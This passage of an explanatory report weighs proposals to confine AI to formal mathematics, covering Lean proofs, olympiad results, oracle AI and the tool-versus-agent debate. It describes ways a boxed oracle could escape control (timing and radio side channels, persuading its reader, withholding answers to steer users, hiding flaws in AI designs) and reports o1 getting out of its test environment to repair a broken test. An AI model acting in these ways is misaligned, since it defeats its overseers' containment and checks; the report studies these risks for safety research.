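# AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and the 2024–2025 olympiad results as a test of mathematics-only AI

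## What a mathematics-only AI is and what the olympiad tests

A mathematics-only AI learns only from mathematics, takes only mathematical questions and gives only mathematical answers. The proposal comes from AI safety, the study of how advanced AI might do harm and how to prevent it. A short program can check a proof no matter how clever the prover was, and a theorem prover has no obvious need to send messages or spend money. So perhaps people could use a very capable AI at little risk if they let it do only mathematics.

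For most of the proposal's history, it was hard to test because machines could solve almost no problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world contest for school pupils. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that two of its programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together reached a silver medallist's score. Other systems reached gold level a year later. Whether an AI can be very strong at mathematics and remain a bounded tool was long a hypothetical question, but it can now be partly tested on real systems.

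### Four senses of "bounded"

"Bounded" can refer to four different limits, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A system can be limited in what it has learned. A program trained only on geometry problems in symbolic form has no information about banks, laboratories or human habits, so it could hardly plan anything that involves them. Training on a large part of the internet gives a program a good deal of information about all of these, even if its owner only asks it about prime numbers.

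The actions a system can take while running are separate from what it learned in training. Suppose the internet-trained program can output only lines of proof, which a checker accepts or rejects. It has information about banks but no way to connect to one. If its owner adds a command line and a network connection, that limit disappears, even though the program's training has not changed.

Neither limit determines what the system pursues, meaning the outcomes its choices tend to bring about. One prover might only search for a proof of the statement it is given, while another might have acquired a wider aim during training, such as getting more computing time, which helps with nearly every proof. The two could be hard to tell apart if both communicate only through the same narrow channel.

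A mathematics-only AI's results can also affect the world once somebody releases them, even if the AI itself is confined to a sealed computer. If a proof contained a fast way to break a widely used cipher, it would matter just as much as if it had come from a connected computer.

A system may be limited in one of these ways but not in the others, so "it only does mathematics" means little as a safety claim unless the speaker says which limit they mean.

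### A formal proof in Lean

Mathematicians normally write natural-language proofs, which mix prose with symbols, for other mathematicians to read. A formal proof is written in a language with exact rules, so that a program can check every step. In *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Avigad, de Moura and colleagues distinguish between using a computer to find a proof and using one to verify an existing proof. Programs built to find proofs tend to gain power and speed at the expense of guaranteed correctness. Verification requires a justification for every inference, down to the axioms.

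Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013. ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, introduces it with a very simple theorem, that the sum of two even integers is even. A lightly adapted version looks like this.

```
theorem even_plus_even (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
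  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, which states that if two integers m and n are even, then m + n is even. The hypotheses that m and n are even are named `hm` and `hn`. The remaining lines are the proof. Before running the first of them, Lean displays the hypotheses and the goal, `⊢ Even (m + n)`, where ⊢ marks what remains to be proved.

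Each line of the proof is a tactic, a command that simplifies the current goal or closes it. The library defines an even number as one of the form r + r, and the proof unpacks that definition.

| Tactic | What it does | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm` | Takes an integer s with m = s + s | `Even (m + n)` |
| `obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn` | Takes an integer t with n = t + t | `Even (m + n)` |
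| `use s + t` | Offers s + t as the number whose double is m + n | `m + n = s + t + (s + t)` |
| `rw [hs, ht]` | Replaces m by s + s and n by t + t | `s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t)` |
| `ring` | Proves the equation by the ordinary laws of algebra | none |

When no goals remain, Lean displays the message "All goals completed!", as shown in *Tactics*, an online guide to the commands. If the author had written `use s` in the third line, the goal would have become m + n = s + s, which is false unless n is zero. No later command could have closed it, and Lean would have returned an error.

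Lean's tactics could themselves contain mistakes, since `ring` alone is a fair-sized program. To catch errors, Lean has the tactics build a complete proof object, which a small proof checker called the kernel then checks from the rules of the logic. According to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, the kernel is a couple of thousand lines of code. Even if whoever or whatever wrote the tactics was careless or dishonest, a false step should still fail at the kernel. Much of the hope for mathematics-only AI depends on this check.

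The definition of `Even` and the tactic `ring` both come from Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users have been building together since 2017. By the lecture's count, it held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions from 772 contributors in July 2026. A prover can cite any of them. For the theorem above, ZIB shows that Lean's search command finds a one-line proof that uses a result about even sums already in the library. If a problem involves objects that Mathlib does not define, somebody has to define them before the problem can be stated in Lean.

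### Getting from prose into Lean

People have written far more mathematics in prose than in any formal language. Google DeepMind says the obstacle to machine learning on formal proofs had been the scarcity of formal material written by people. Autoformalization is an attempt to overcome this scarcity by having a machine translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language such as Lean. The lecture uses the word for both translating a statement and then finding a proof of it. Because these tasks go wrong in different ways, this report uses the word only for translation from here on.

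A bad translation into a formal statement is harder to catch than a failed proof search. The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but it can't check statement fidelity, which is whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant.

*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example of how translation into Lean can fail. The claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd might be mistranslated as "if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd." No prime equals 4, so this statement is true only because there are no cases to check. The theorem has the right name and conclusion, and Lean correctly accepts a short proof of it, but the proof does not establish the original claim.

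Subtler failures come from Lean's conventions. Mathlib gives functions a value even where they are normally undefined, so x/0 and the logarithm of 0 both equal 0. A translator who forgets to exclude zero has written a partly different problem, which may be false or have an easy proof unrelated to the original. Translating the Lean statement back into prose and comparing it with the source can catch some of these errors, but a person or model still has to judge whether the two match, and Lean's kernel cannot check that judgement.

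### Language models and training by reward

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. If it is trained on Lean proofs, it writes Lean tactics. A general base model is a large language model trained on broad text and code, which developers then adapt to particular tasks. It is the usual starting point because it already handles language, programming and a good deal of mathematics. It has also learned from whatever else was in the text, which makes it harder to claim that a system built on it has learned only mathematics.

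In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Formal mathematics suits this method unusually well. The lecture describes the common design of formal provers as a loop in which a language model suggests the next tactic, Lean runs it and returns a new goal or an error, and a search procedure uses the result to choose what to try next. The system receives the reward when the kernel accepts a finished proof, so no person has to grade it and persuasive writing doesn't affect the reward. For natural-language proofs, developers need another source of reward, such as human graders or a second model, and either can be wrong.

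Rewarding accepted proofs makes a system better at producing them, but this does not by itself show what the trained system pursues, since different aims could lead to the same high score.

### How the olympiad works

The IMO began in 1959 with seven countries, and more than 110 now take part. Each sends up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, countries submit new problems from pre-university mathematics, each with a solution, and a committee of the host country draws up a shortlist. The Jury, mainly team leaders, picks six. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers.

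Contestants answer with full written proofs. Team leaders and the host's markers assess each proof separately against an agreed scheme, then settle on a whole-number score from 0 to 7. An incomplete proof can earn some of the points. A perfect total across the six problems is 42. According to the IMO's summary, only a few of the more than 600 contestants reach it in any year, and sometimes nobody does.

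The Jury sets the minimum score for each medal each year, after the marking. About half the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio near 1:2:3. Myers (2026) reports in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that since 2015 the Jury has debated and voted on the numbers of medals without seeing which scores they correspond to, so that leaders are less tempted to vote in favour of their own teams.

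The medal cutoffs therefore change from year to year. In 2024 gold required 29 points, and the DeepMind programs scored 28. In 2025 it required 35, the score for five complete solutions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that models from Google and OpenAI solved five problems that year, just enough for gold. In 2026 the gold cutoff was 29 again, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). A medal colour reflects a rank among one year's contestants on one set of six problems, so it is a poor way to compare machines across years.

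Partial credit can decide a medal. One British contestant in 2026 took gold with four complete solutions and a single point on a fifth problem. The DeepMind programs had four complete solutions in 2024 and no points elsewhere. A system that produces only finished formal proofs has little chance of earning partial credit for a promising start. "Gold level" and "silver level" are comparisons with contestants' results, since an AI system cannot enter as a contestant and may work under different conditions. In 2024 people translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some of them.

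### What a high score measures

All six problems require rigour and a solid command of competition mathematics. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* argues that the easier ones require little else. The harder ones also require abstraction (finding general truths about the objects in the problem), an idea beyond the standard methods, and long chains of steps. A total of 35 can mean different things depending on how hard that year's middle problems were.

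Every olympiad problem has also already been solved with school-level tools, and a committee has judged that a gifted teenager could solve it in an afternoon. Researchers have no such assurance about their problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, compares the time involved, which is about an hour and a half for each olympiad problem and months or years for good research. Terence Tao, a former olympiad gold medallist and one of the best-known research mathematicians, makes a similar point to students in *On requests for career advice*. He writes that olympiad training may help finish individual steps quickly, but most of a research solution comes from reading the literature, trying special cases and looking for counterexamples.

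Much of mathematical research is not problem solving. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) divides the work into six stages, one of which is solving a stated problem. Others are noticing a phenomenon and framing a conjecture about it, and understanding why a finished proof works. *First Proof* (2026), which put ten research-level questions to AI systems, makes a similar division and explicitly limits itself to answering questions that people have chosen, because that part is the easiest to specify and measure. Like the olympiad, then, tests built from far harder mathematics leave out choosing questions and building theories.

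None of this puts research beyond machines. According to the chronology on the *About* page of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, OpenAI announced progress on ten research-level problems in August 2026 and supplied Lean certificates. But the parts of research that the olympiad omits are a particular problem for the mathematics-only proposal. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out that journals judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, while Lean checks only correctness. It will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 as readily as a deep theorem. A system rewarded only for accepted proofs therefore does not learn what is worth proving. Either people must keep supplying the questions, or the system must learn mathematical taste from somewhere, most obviously from what people have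 written. It is unclear how much of that writing a mathematics-only AI could take in while still being bounded in what it has learned.

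## The case for confining an AI to mathematics

People who favour mathematics-only AI disagree about how much human writing it may learn from. Some would give it none, while others would let it read everything as long as it outputs only checkable mathematics. They disagree because they have different reasons for wanting the confinement. One is that an AI with no information about people or machines has little to plan with. Another is that people can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. A third is that a program limited to answering mathematical questions has few ways to act, and a fourth is that the answers might be valuable enough to justify the trouble. These arguments rest on different premises, so a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

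### A system that has learned nothing about people

Donald Hobson describes the strictest version in an online essay, *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*. His model would start from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics. People would add definitions of common concepts, defining gradients in terms of limits, limits in terms of real numbers, and so on back to sets, but they would supply no proofs. A program would generate random grammatical statements in the formal language, and the model would practice by trying to prove or disprove each one. Hobson hopes the model would build up useful intermediate theorems and rules of thumb as it practiced.

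A model trained like this would have no prose in its training data, and Hobson expects it to have little information about human psychology, quantum physics or the processor it runs on. He also argues that training would do little to make the model learn about its users, even if that data contained some trace of them. Training adjusts the model to answer formal questions well, and predicting those questions, or inferring something about the person asking, would hardly improve its answers.

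In its extreme form, the argument starts from the Peano axioms, which characterise the whole numbers but do not imply that a physical world exists. Some game-playing programs have learned from self-play, without any human games. A system that learned in a similar way from axioms alone could not deduce from them that it runs on a computer or that anybody owns the computer. Adding computer code to the training would weaken the argument. Developers would first have to strip out variable names and other clues to the world the code came from.

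Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), argue more generally for work on advanced AI that has no model of human thinking or preferences, and they give theorem proving as an example of a task that does not depend on people. Suppose engineers ask an AI to design a city's transport system and then inspect the design. If the AI has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good to the inspectors but is bad for the city, so their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. The paper compares this with a student who studies past papers instead of the subject, and whose marks rise but become a poorer guide to what the student knows.

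Ignorance does not remove this problem entirely. If engineers keep rejecting designs that look wrong and debugging the system each time, they may end up with a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions. In formal mathematics, the kernel checks most of the work, and knowing psychology does not help get a false step past it. Their point about audits therefore matters mainly for what people still judge by reading, such as whether a definition captures the right idea.

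Another argument for confining an AI to mathematics concerns programming errors. If someone gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the objective, a system that pursues the opposite of solving puzzles would probably be less disastrous than one that pursues the opposite of what people want.

The case for limiting what a system learns assumes that harmful plans need information that mathematics does not contain, and that developers can keep such information out as the system gets stronger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces agency to a combination of intelligence, some means of acting on the world, and goal-directedness, and proposes preventing goal-directedness so that the AI is not an agent. Hobson's model would instead reason well but know only mathematics.

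A commenter on *AI that shouldn't work yet kind of does*, another of Hobson's proposals, hopes for AIs that become superhuman at proofs while staying poor at manipulating people, but doubts that this can work for arbitrarily capable AIs. The argument also does not support a prover built on a general base model, even if its owner strictly limits its outputs to Lean.

### A weak checker can judge a strong prover

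Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would accept a proof from any AI, even a hostile one, because people who can check a proof need not trust its author. Their proposal therefore does not depend on keeping the AI ignorant.

The argument starts from the fact that a formal proof is a string of symbols. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a checker only has to read through one string. A checker for the formal system Metamath can be written in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

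If a language has two symbols and a proof is 40 symbols long, there are 2⁴⁰ strings of that length, about 1.1 trillion. If a prover correctly guesses a statement halfway through the proof, it can look for two proofs of 20 symbols each, which leaves 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ strings, about 2.1 million. Guessing the right statement takes mathematical insight, but a proof can be checked without it, using the same amount of computation whether the proof came from insight or blind search.

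Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that no system can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it becomes, and they build a plan for general AI on this. Its main part is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it will meet a stated specification. AI could do most of the work of finding a suitable algorithm, writing the specification and the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. But Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, and they forbid AI to write the proof checker. Computers built for the purpose would run only programs with a valid proof.

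When they wrote, the plan still lacked a strong enough prover. The best result they cited came from a Meta system that proved 82.6% of Metamath theorems, and they thought AI might soon become better than people at proving things about programs. The olympiad results are much more relevant to that expectation than to the rest of the plan.

Tegmark and Omohundro also make a bolder claim, that proof is the only path to controllable general AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from them. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. But a proof can be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search leaves people unsure whether the program has a flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro would not run such a program, which is safe but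 could rule out a lot of useful software.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) also leaves open how developers produced the AI and how they contain it. The guarantee comes from a verifier, a specification and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect their surroundings. Pure mathematics is the easy case because a theorem about primes holds no matter how anyone reacts to it, so no world model is needed. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about drones and DNA synthesis machines, and those proofs require an accurate model of the physics as well.

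*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows how far developers can take distrust of the prover in practice. In the project it describes, AI agents write every theory, proof and line of code. Nobody reviews the code or proofs, and only the specification needs human review. The project addresses a weakness in Verus, a program verifier that relies on a separate solver's result instead of checking proofs itself. It requires the solver to supply a certificate that a simpler program can check. If the solver reports that some values make a logical formula true, it can supply those values for anyone to substitute into the formula. If it reports that no values work, it must supply a refutation, and verified checkers for refutations already exist for the simplest kind of logic. The project still requires some trust because AI agents also wrote its checkers, contrary to Tegmark and Omohundro's rule, and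 verifying those checkers depends on Verus and its solver.

Easy checking limits what a system's results can change, since nobody acts on a theorem or program that fails the check. It does not limit what the prover has learned or what it pursues. The argument depends on a correct checker that the prover cannot tamper with, a formal statement that matches what people meant, and users who never act on unchecked results. If all these conditions hold, the prover's character matters much less, at least for false claims, though a true theorem with harmful uses would still pass the check.

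### A system that only answers questions

A person might still prefer a prover with very limited output. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities. A mathematician enters some hypotheses and a proposed inequality, and the tool returns either a formal proof or the word "unknown". The failures Levine lists are all limited to bad answers. The tool might prove a weaker statement than the mathematician intended, do well on short routine problems but fail on the one lemma that matters, or break down at zero denominators, which were rare in its training.

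In AI safety, a system that only answers questions is called an oracle. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, point out that the word can mean either a superintelligent system that takes questions on any subject or a component that a larger AI consults about one subject. Ideally, a general oracle could influence the world only through the person reading its answers, so researchers might use it to design safer agents before they know how to give an AI the right values.

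The user is also the weak point, because a general oracle might persuade them to give it more power. Sarma and Hay review several proposed precautions, such as physically isolating the system, allowing only yes-or-no answers, and resetting it after each question so that it cannot persuade the user gradually over many questions. Restricting the answers to mathematics also leaves less room for persuasion. In the extreme case, the oracle reports only whether a statement has a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. A Lean proof leaves far more room, since the prover chooses thousands of symbols, but people can let Lean's kernel check the proof and read only the theorem themselves.

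This argument concerns what a system can do while running. Its premise is that the system can affect the outside world only through its answers, which carry too little information to steer whoever receives them. If that premise holds, the argument applies even to a system that has learned a great deal about people.

Sarma and Hay are mostly interested in mathematical components for larger AIs, and they treat computer algebra systems as early examples. These programs differentiate, integrate, simplify and solve equations. They are large collections of algorithms that do not always fit together, although they look like single systems with exact rules. When solving (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0, such a program may simplify the left side to x − 1 and then report x = 1, where the original expression is 0/0. Similarly, the usual formula for the integral of xⁿ, xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), fails at n = −1 because it divides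 by zero, although the correct integral is ln x.

An error like this early in a long calculation can corrupt everything after it, and Sarma and Hay worry that a larger AI could exploit such errors to manipulate its user. They propose combining computer algebra with theorem provers. They describe a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which neither Maple, a computer algebra system, nor Isabelle, a proof assistant, could complete alone. Isabelle sets up the induction, which assumes x⁵ ≤ 5ˣ and has to show (x + 1)⁵ ≤ 5ˣ⁺¹. Maple expands the left side into x⁵ + 5x⁴ + 10x³ + 10x² + 5x + 1, though Isabelle has to accept this expansion without checking it. When x is at least 5, the sum is less than 5x⁵, which is at most 5 × 5ˣ = 5ˣ⁺¹.

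The research problems they propose mostly concern that trust:

- Build computer algebra inside a proof assistant, so that the assistant proves every simplification. Existing computer algebra systems represent hundreds of person-years of work, so they suggest finding the most widely used algorithms first.
- Estimate how much a computer algebra step should lower confidence in a proof, using what experts know about each algorithm's weak spots. A doubtful step near the start should probably count for more.
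- Write proof checkers for combined systems, and connect proof assistants to other kinds of automated solver.
- Predict how much existing algorithms could do with far more computing power.
- Study how computer algebra has changed the way physicists and mathematicians think.

Lean's `ring` tactic, which finished the proof about even numbers, already does the first of these for ordinary algebra, because it builds a proof for the kernel to check. Sarma and Hay see a sound mathematical component as an addition to other controls. It gives the larger AI fewer flaws to exploit, but they never claim that it makes that AI safe.

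### What the answers would be good for

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that narrow systems may generalise in fewer unexpected ways but also have fewer uses. It includes among them "STEM AI", a system confined to science, engineering and mathematics. Defenders of confinement therefore need to say what such a system would be for.

Hobson's answer is alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Programs are mathematical objects, so a formal prover can work on the question "Will program X do Y?" He would give his model a toy problem and ask for short programs that solve it, along with many short, provable theorems about each program. To avoid trivial results, he would discard theorems that also hold for a program that just returns its input, or that a copy of the model a tenth of the size could prove. People would then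 read the surviving programs and theorems for new ideas about AI design. To limit what the results can do, as well as what the model has learned, he warns these readers never to run the programs with large amounts of computing power, or even to install anything capable of running them.

Levine is recruiting mathematicians, not arguing for confined AI, but gives some reason to think that alignment theory contains questions of the right form. One concerns two programs that can read each other's code and must each choose whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate, although it might seem that each would wait forever for the other.

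The proof uses Löb's theorem. Write □φ for "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". The theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. A practical program can search only proofs up to some length k, and how large k must be is an open problem. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have automated the writing of Lean proofs of cooperation between pairs of programs. Work like this needs no information about human beings, although a person had to pose the question.

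Tegmark and Omohundro mainly want secure software. They point to recurring flaws in basic tools such as SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Engineers have written and verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with enormous effort, and a strong prover could make such work routine.

Mathematical tools have sped up science before. Sarma and Hay mention Schoonschip, one of the first computer algebra systems, whose calculations in quantum field theory led to the theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force. Physicists supplied the equations and knew what the results meant.

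All these hopes depend on people being able to state what they need as exact mathematical questions. They also require the results to have large effects, which is hard to reconcile with any limit on what those results can change. Kumar and Garrabrant sympathize with the approach but say it is not obvious how solving a task like theorem proving would lead to a good future.

In *AI that shouldn't work yet kind of does*, Hobson tries to get around the shortage of questions. He would train a prover, "ZFCbot", purely on formal mathematics and then freeze it. A separate language model would train on papers and ordinary text while sending questions to the prover, learning to connect informal ideas with formal ones. As a test, he would ask the system for a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The Machine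 Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has published such a paper, which Hobson would keep out of the training data to see whether the system could write one as good.

He thinks a dangerous program could not easily hide in the prover. A proof of at most a million symbols that follows another program's computation one step at a time can cover at most about a million steps, which is very little for a capable AI. People could also supervise the exchange by reading the theorems and skipping the proofs. But only the prover is confined to mathematics. The language model that chooses the questions and writes the papers has learned about people, politics and economics, and the commenter who hopes for uneven ability finds it far more worrying than the prover.

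## The case that confinement fails or makes the AI useless

Hobson's confined prover needs an unconfined language model to supply the statements it proves. Critics suspect that other confined systems would have the same limitation, and that the valuable part of the work tends to lie outside whatever part people have made safe. Some also doubt that developers would keep a strong prover confined for long, or that a program could become very good at mathematics without becoming good at much else. These doubts are independent, so answering one would not answer the others.

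### An oracle too restricted to be useful

In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that if she gets its other goals wrong, her safety depends on giving it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to state formally. He adds that an AI that could act in the world might protect people from hostile AIs, and that an oracle gives up much of that benefit, which would be a bad trade if it were only 0.01% safer.

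Alice keeps adding restrictions, and Bob keeps finding problems with them.

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| A sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for answers | The radio waves depend on currents in the computer, which the AI might learn to control |
| Three layers of simulation, and no information about the hardware | The AI can manipulate the person who reads its answers |
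| No information about people | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| Answers of only a few bits | The timing of an answer also carries information |
| Control of the timing | A few bits are not good for anything interesting |
| A question about which of two policies would better reduce the danger from AI | A hostile AI could pick the answer that leads to another hostile AI later |

Her final design no longer lets the AI give open answers. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI writes a proof of it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. A verifier reads the proof, outputs 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite, so nobody ever sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless.

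Alice suggests asking the box whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. She says the box could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob doesn't deny this, but he thinks it would help his own field very little, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems. Researchers at MIRI are rarely in the position of knowing exactly which theorem they want but not whether it holds, and they have never stayed in it for more than about a week. If the box had been available all along, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but his field would be ahead by only a week or a month.

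Alice then asks whether the AI could also propose theorems, perhaps by describing a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors and trust them to keep its goals. This worries Bob more, because people would be reading an outline for a new AI from a source they cannot trust, and the outline might hide a flaw in how the new AI makes decisions.

An AI that proposes its own theorems can send out far more information than one that only proves preset theorems. Twenty preset theorems give at most 20 bits, one per theorem, and the AI cannot set those bits freely. No proof of a false statement will pass, so the AI can only withhold proofs of true ones. A single proposed theorem of 200 symbols from an alphabet of 64 can carry 1,200 bits, and the AI chooses every symbol.

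Bob's claim that the box is useless depends heavily on what people want it for. He judges it by whether it could avert a catastrophe and by how much it would speed up one small field, and his figures are an insider's impression of that field. Software verification looks different because the specification supplies the theorem in advance and the proof takes most of the effort, as it did for the seL4 kernel. An engineer who already has the program would value a trustworthy "1" highly.

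Yes-or-no answers can also yield more than Bob concedes. One comment under the dialogue likens the box to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Another explains how to recover the whole assignment. The user asks whether a solution exists that starts with 1, then fixes that digit and asks about the next, so a solution of 1,000 binary digits takes about 1,000 questions. People could extract circuit designs, complete proofs or anything else that a program can check. But if several solutions exist, a dishonest oracle can steer the user towards one of them by declining to answer at the right moments, which partly reopens the channel that Alice was trying to close.

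Bob's last objection also has a weakness. The theorems he has in mind are about AI design. A conjecture about prime numbers may carry just as many bits, but to exploit them the AI would need some information about its readers and an aim beyond proving things. Hobson's prover, trained only on formal statements, would have very little of that information. Bob replies that an AI might deduce it from its own code, but he doesn't show how. His objection is much stronger against a prover built on a general base model.

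Yudkowsky argues that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should say exactly how they would use it, because the details often show that the plan is either not very safe or not very useful. Hobson specifies that people would read a prover's programs and theorems for ideas about AI design, which is close to what Bob fears. Hobson's rule against running those programs with much computing power removes only part of the danger, since a reader can still carry a bad idea into a later design.

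### Pressure towards agency

Even if a confined prover would be safe and useful, its owners might not keep it confined. The debate about this began with Karnofsky's (2012) defence of limited systems in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the organisation now called MIRI. One of his objections was that MIRI assumed a very capable AI would be an agent.

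Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. Karnofsky says a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given data D. A tool then displays A and the reasons for it, while an agent carries A out. If programmers can separate the steps, they can leave out the execution.

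He distinguishes such a tool, which has no overall aim to contain, from the usual idea of an oracle, which has its own aims and is kept in a box. His claim is about what a system pursues, so it would hold even without the sealed chamber on the Moon.

Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. He argued that a tool could take part in a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool. It could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more instead of collecting it itself. Some people had told him that competitors would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He thought programmers that reckless would also ignore any safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

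Yudkowsky replied later that year that the problem lies in harmless-seeming words such as "display". If someone asks a chess program why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search tree with billions of branches. A useful program has to pick out a short explanation, and if it picks explanations for their effect on the user's beliefs, it has started to optimise a person. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, an online post, discusses a patient who asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him he will soon die in terrible pain, and he kills himself in horror, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The post defends tools by arguing that a well-designed one would choose its answer separately from how it presents the answer. But it concedes that the more precisely a tool is defined this way, the less likely it seems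 that nearly all powerful AIs will be tools.

Much of Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to formal mathematics. He imagines a program that recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, when nobody can verify that the resulting protein will fold as promised, so people would have to trust the answer. Lean can check a formal proof, however poor the explanation that comes with it.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* moves the argument from what is possible to what people will choose. The economic half of the argument starts from a limit on speed. If a human supervisor takes up a fraction h of the time a process needs, making everything else instantaneous speeds it up by a factor of at most 1/h. A supervisor who accounts for half the time therefore limits the speedup to a factor of two. As programs improve, owners gain more by removing the person. Chess players once did well by choosing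 among a program's suggestions, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided their games.

The other half of the argument concerns learning, and it is a stronger objection to mathematics-only AI. Gwern argues that a program which chooses what to compute and what to learn from will become more capable than one that passively receives data. Suppose a learner must locate, to within a thousandth, the point between 0 and 1 where labels change from "no" to "yes". If it receives labelled points at random, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it can ask about the midpoint, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, it needs only ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, the Go program that reached professional strength by imitating human games and superhuman strength only after playing against itself.

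Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. He acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof does not show that agents do better, so the evidence for that has to come from the examples.

Most of those examples involve very mild actions, such as a network choosing which part of its input to attend to, how long to compute, or which problem to practise on next. A prover could do all of this without sending anything outside Lean. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to expect strong provers to choose and adjust their own steps, but a much weaker reason to expect them to need email. He would reply that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings, and that a program can do more if it can control more of the layers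 between them. Controlling the outer layers probably adds little for olympiad problems. In research, a prover that cannot search the literature, run computer experiments or ask colleagues might fall behind one that can.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way to reach the same result. If someone asks a tool for the best plan for using its owner's resources, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. A formal proof is not a plan and cannot contain such advice, but the tool could give it if the owner asked how to organise a programme of mathematical research.

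The economic claim has critics. Gwern's reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow services will win in the market despite the advantages of agency. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* grants that people could retrain even an AI that is blind to the world into a general agent, but adds that the same danger applies to nearly every line of safety research. On the other side, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that AI companies now pursue agency deliberately because their customers want it. It also reports that o1, an OpenAI model, got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. That is evidence about general language models trained on hard tasks, and its implications are less clear for a program that has only worked in Lean.

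These arguments don't show that a bounded prover is impossible. At most, they give reason to expect that such provers will lose to more agentic rivals or that their owners will turn them into something else. The history of real systems can provide evidence about both predictions.

### Mathematics as a road to general intelligence

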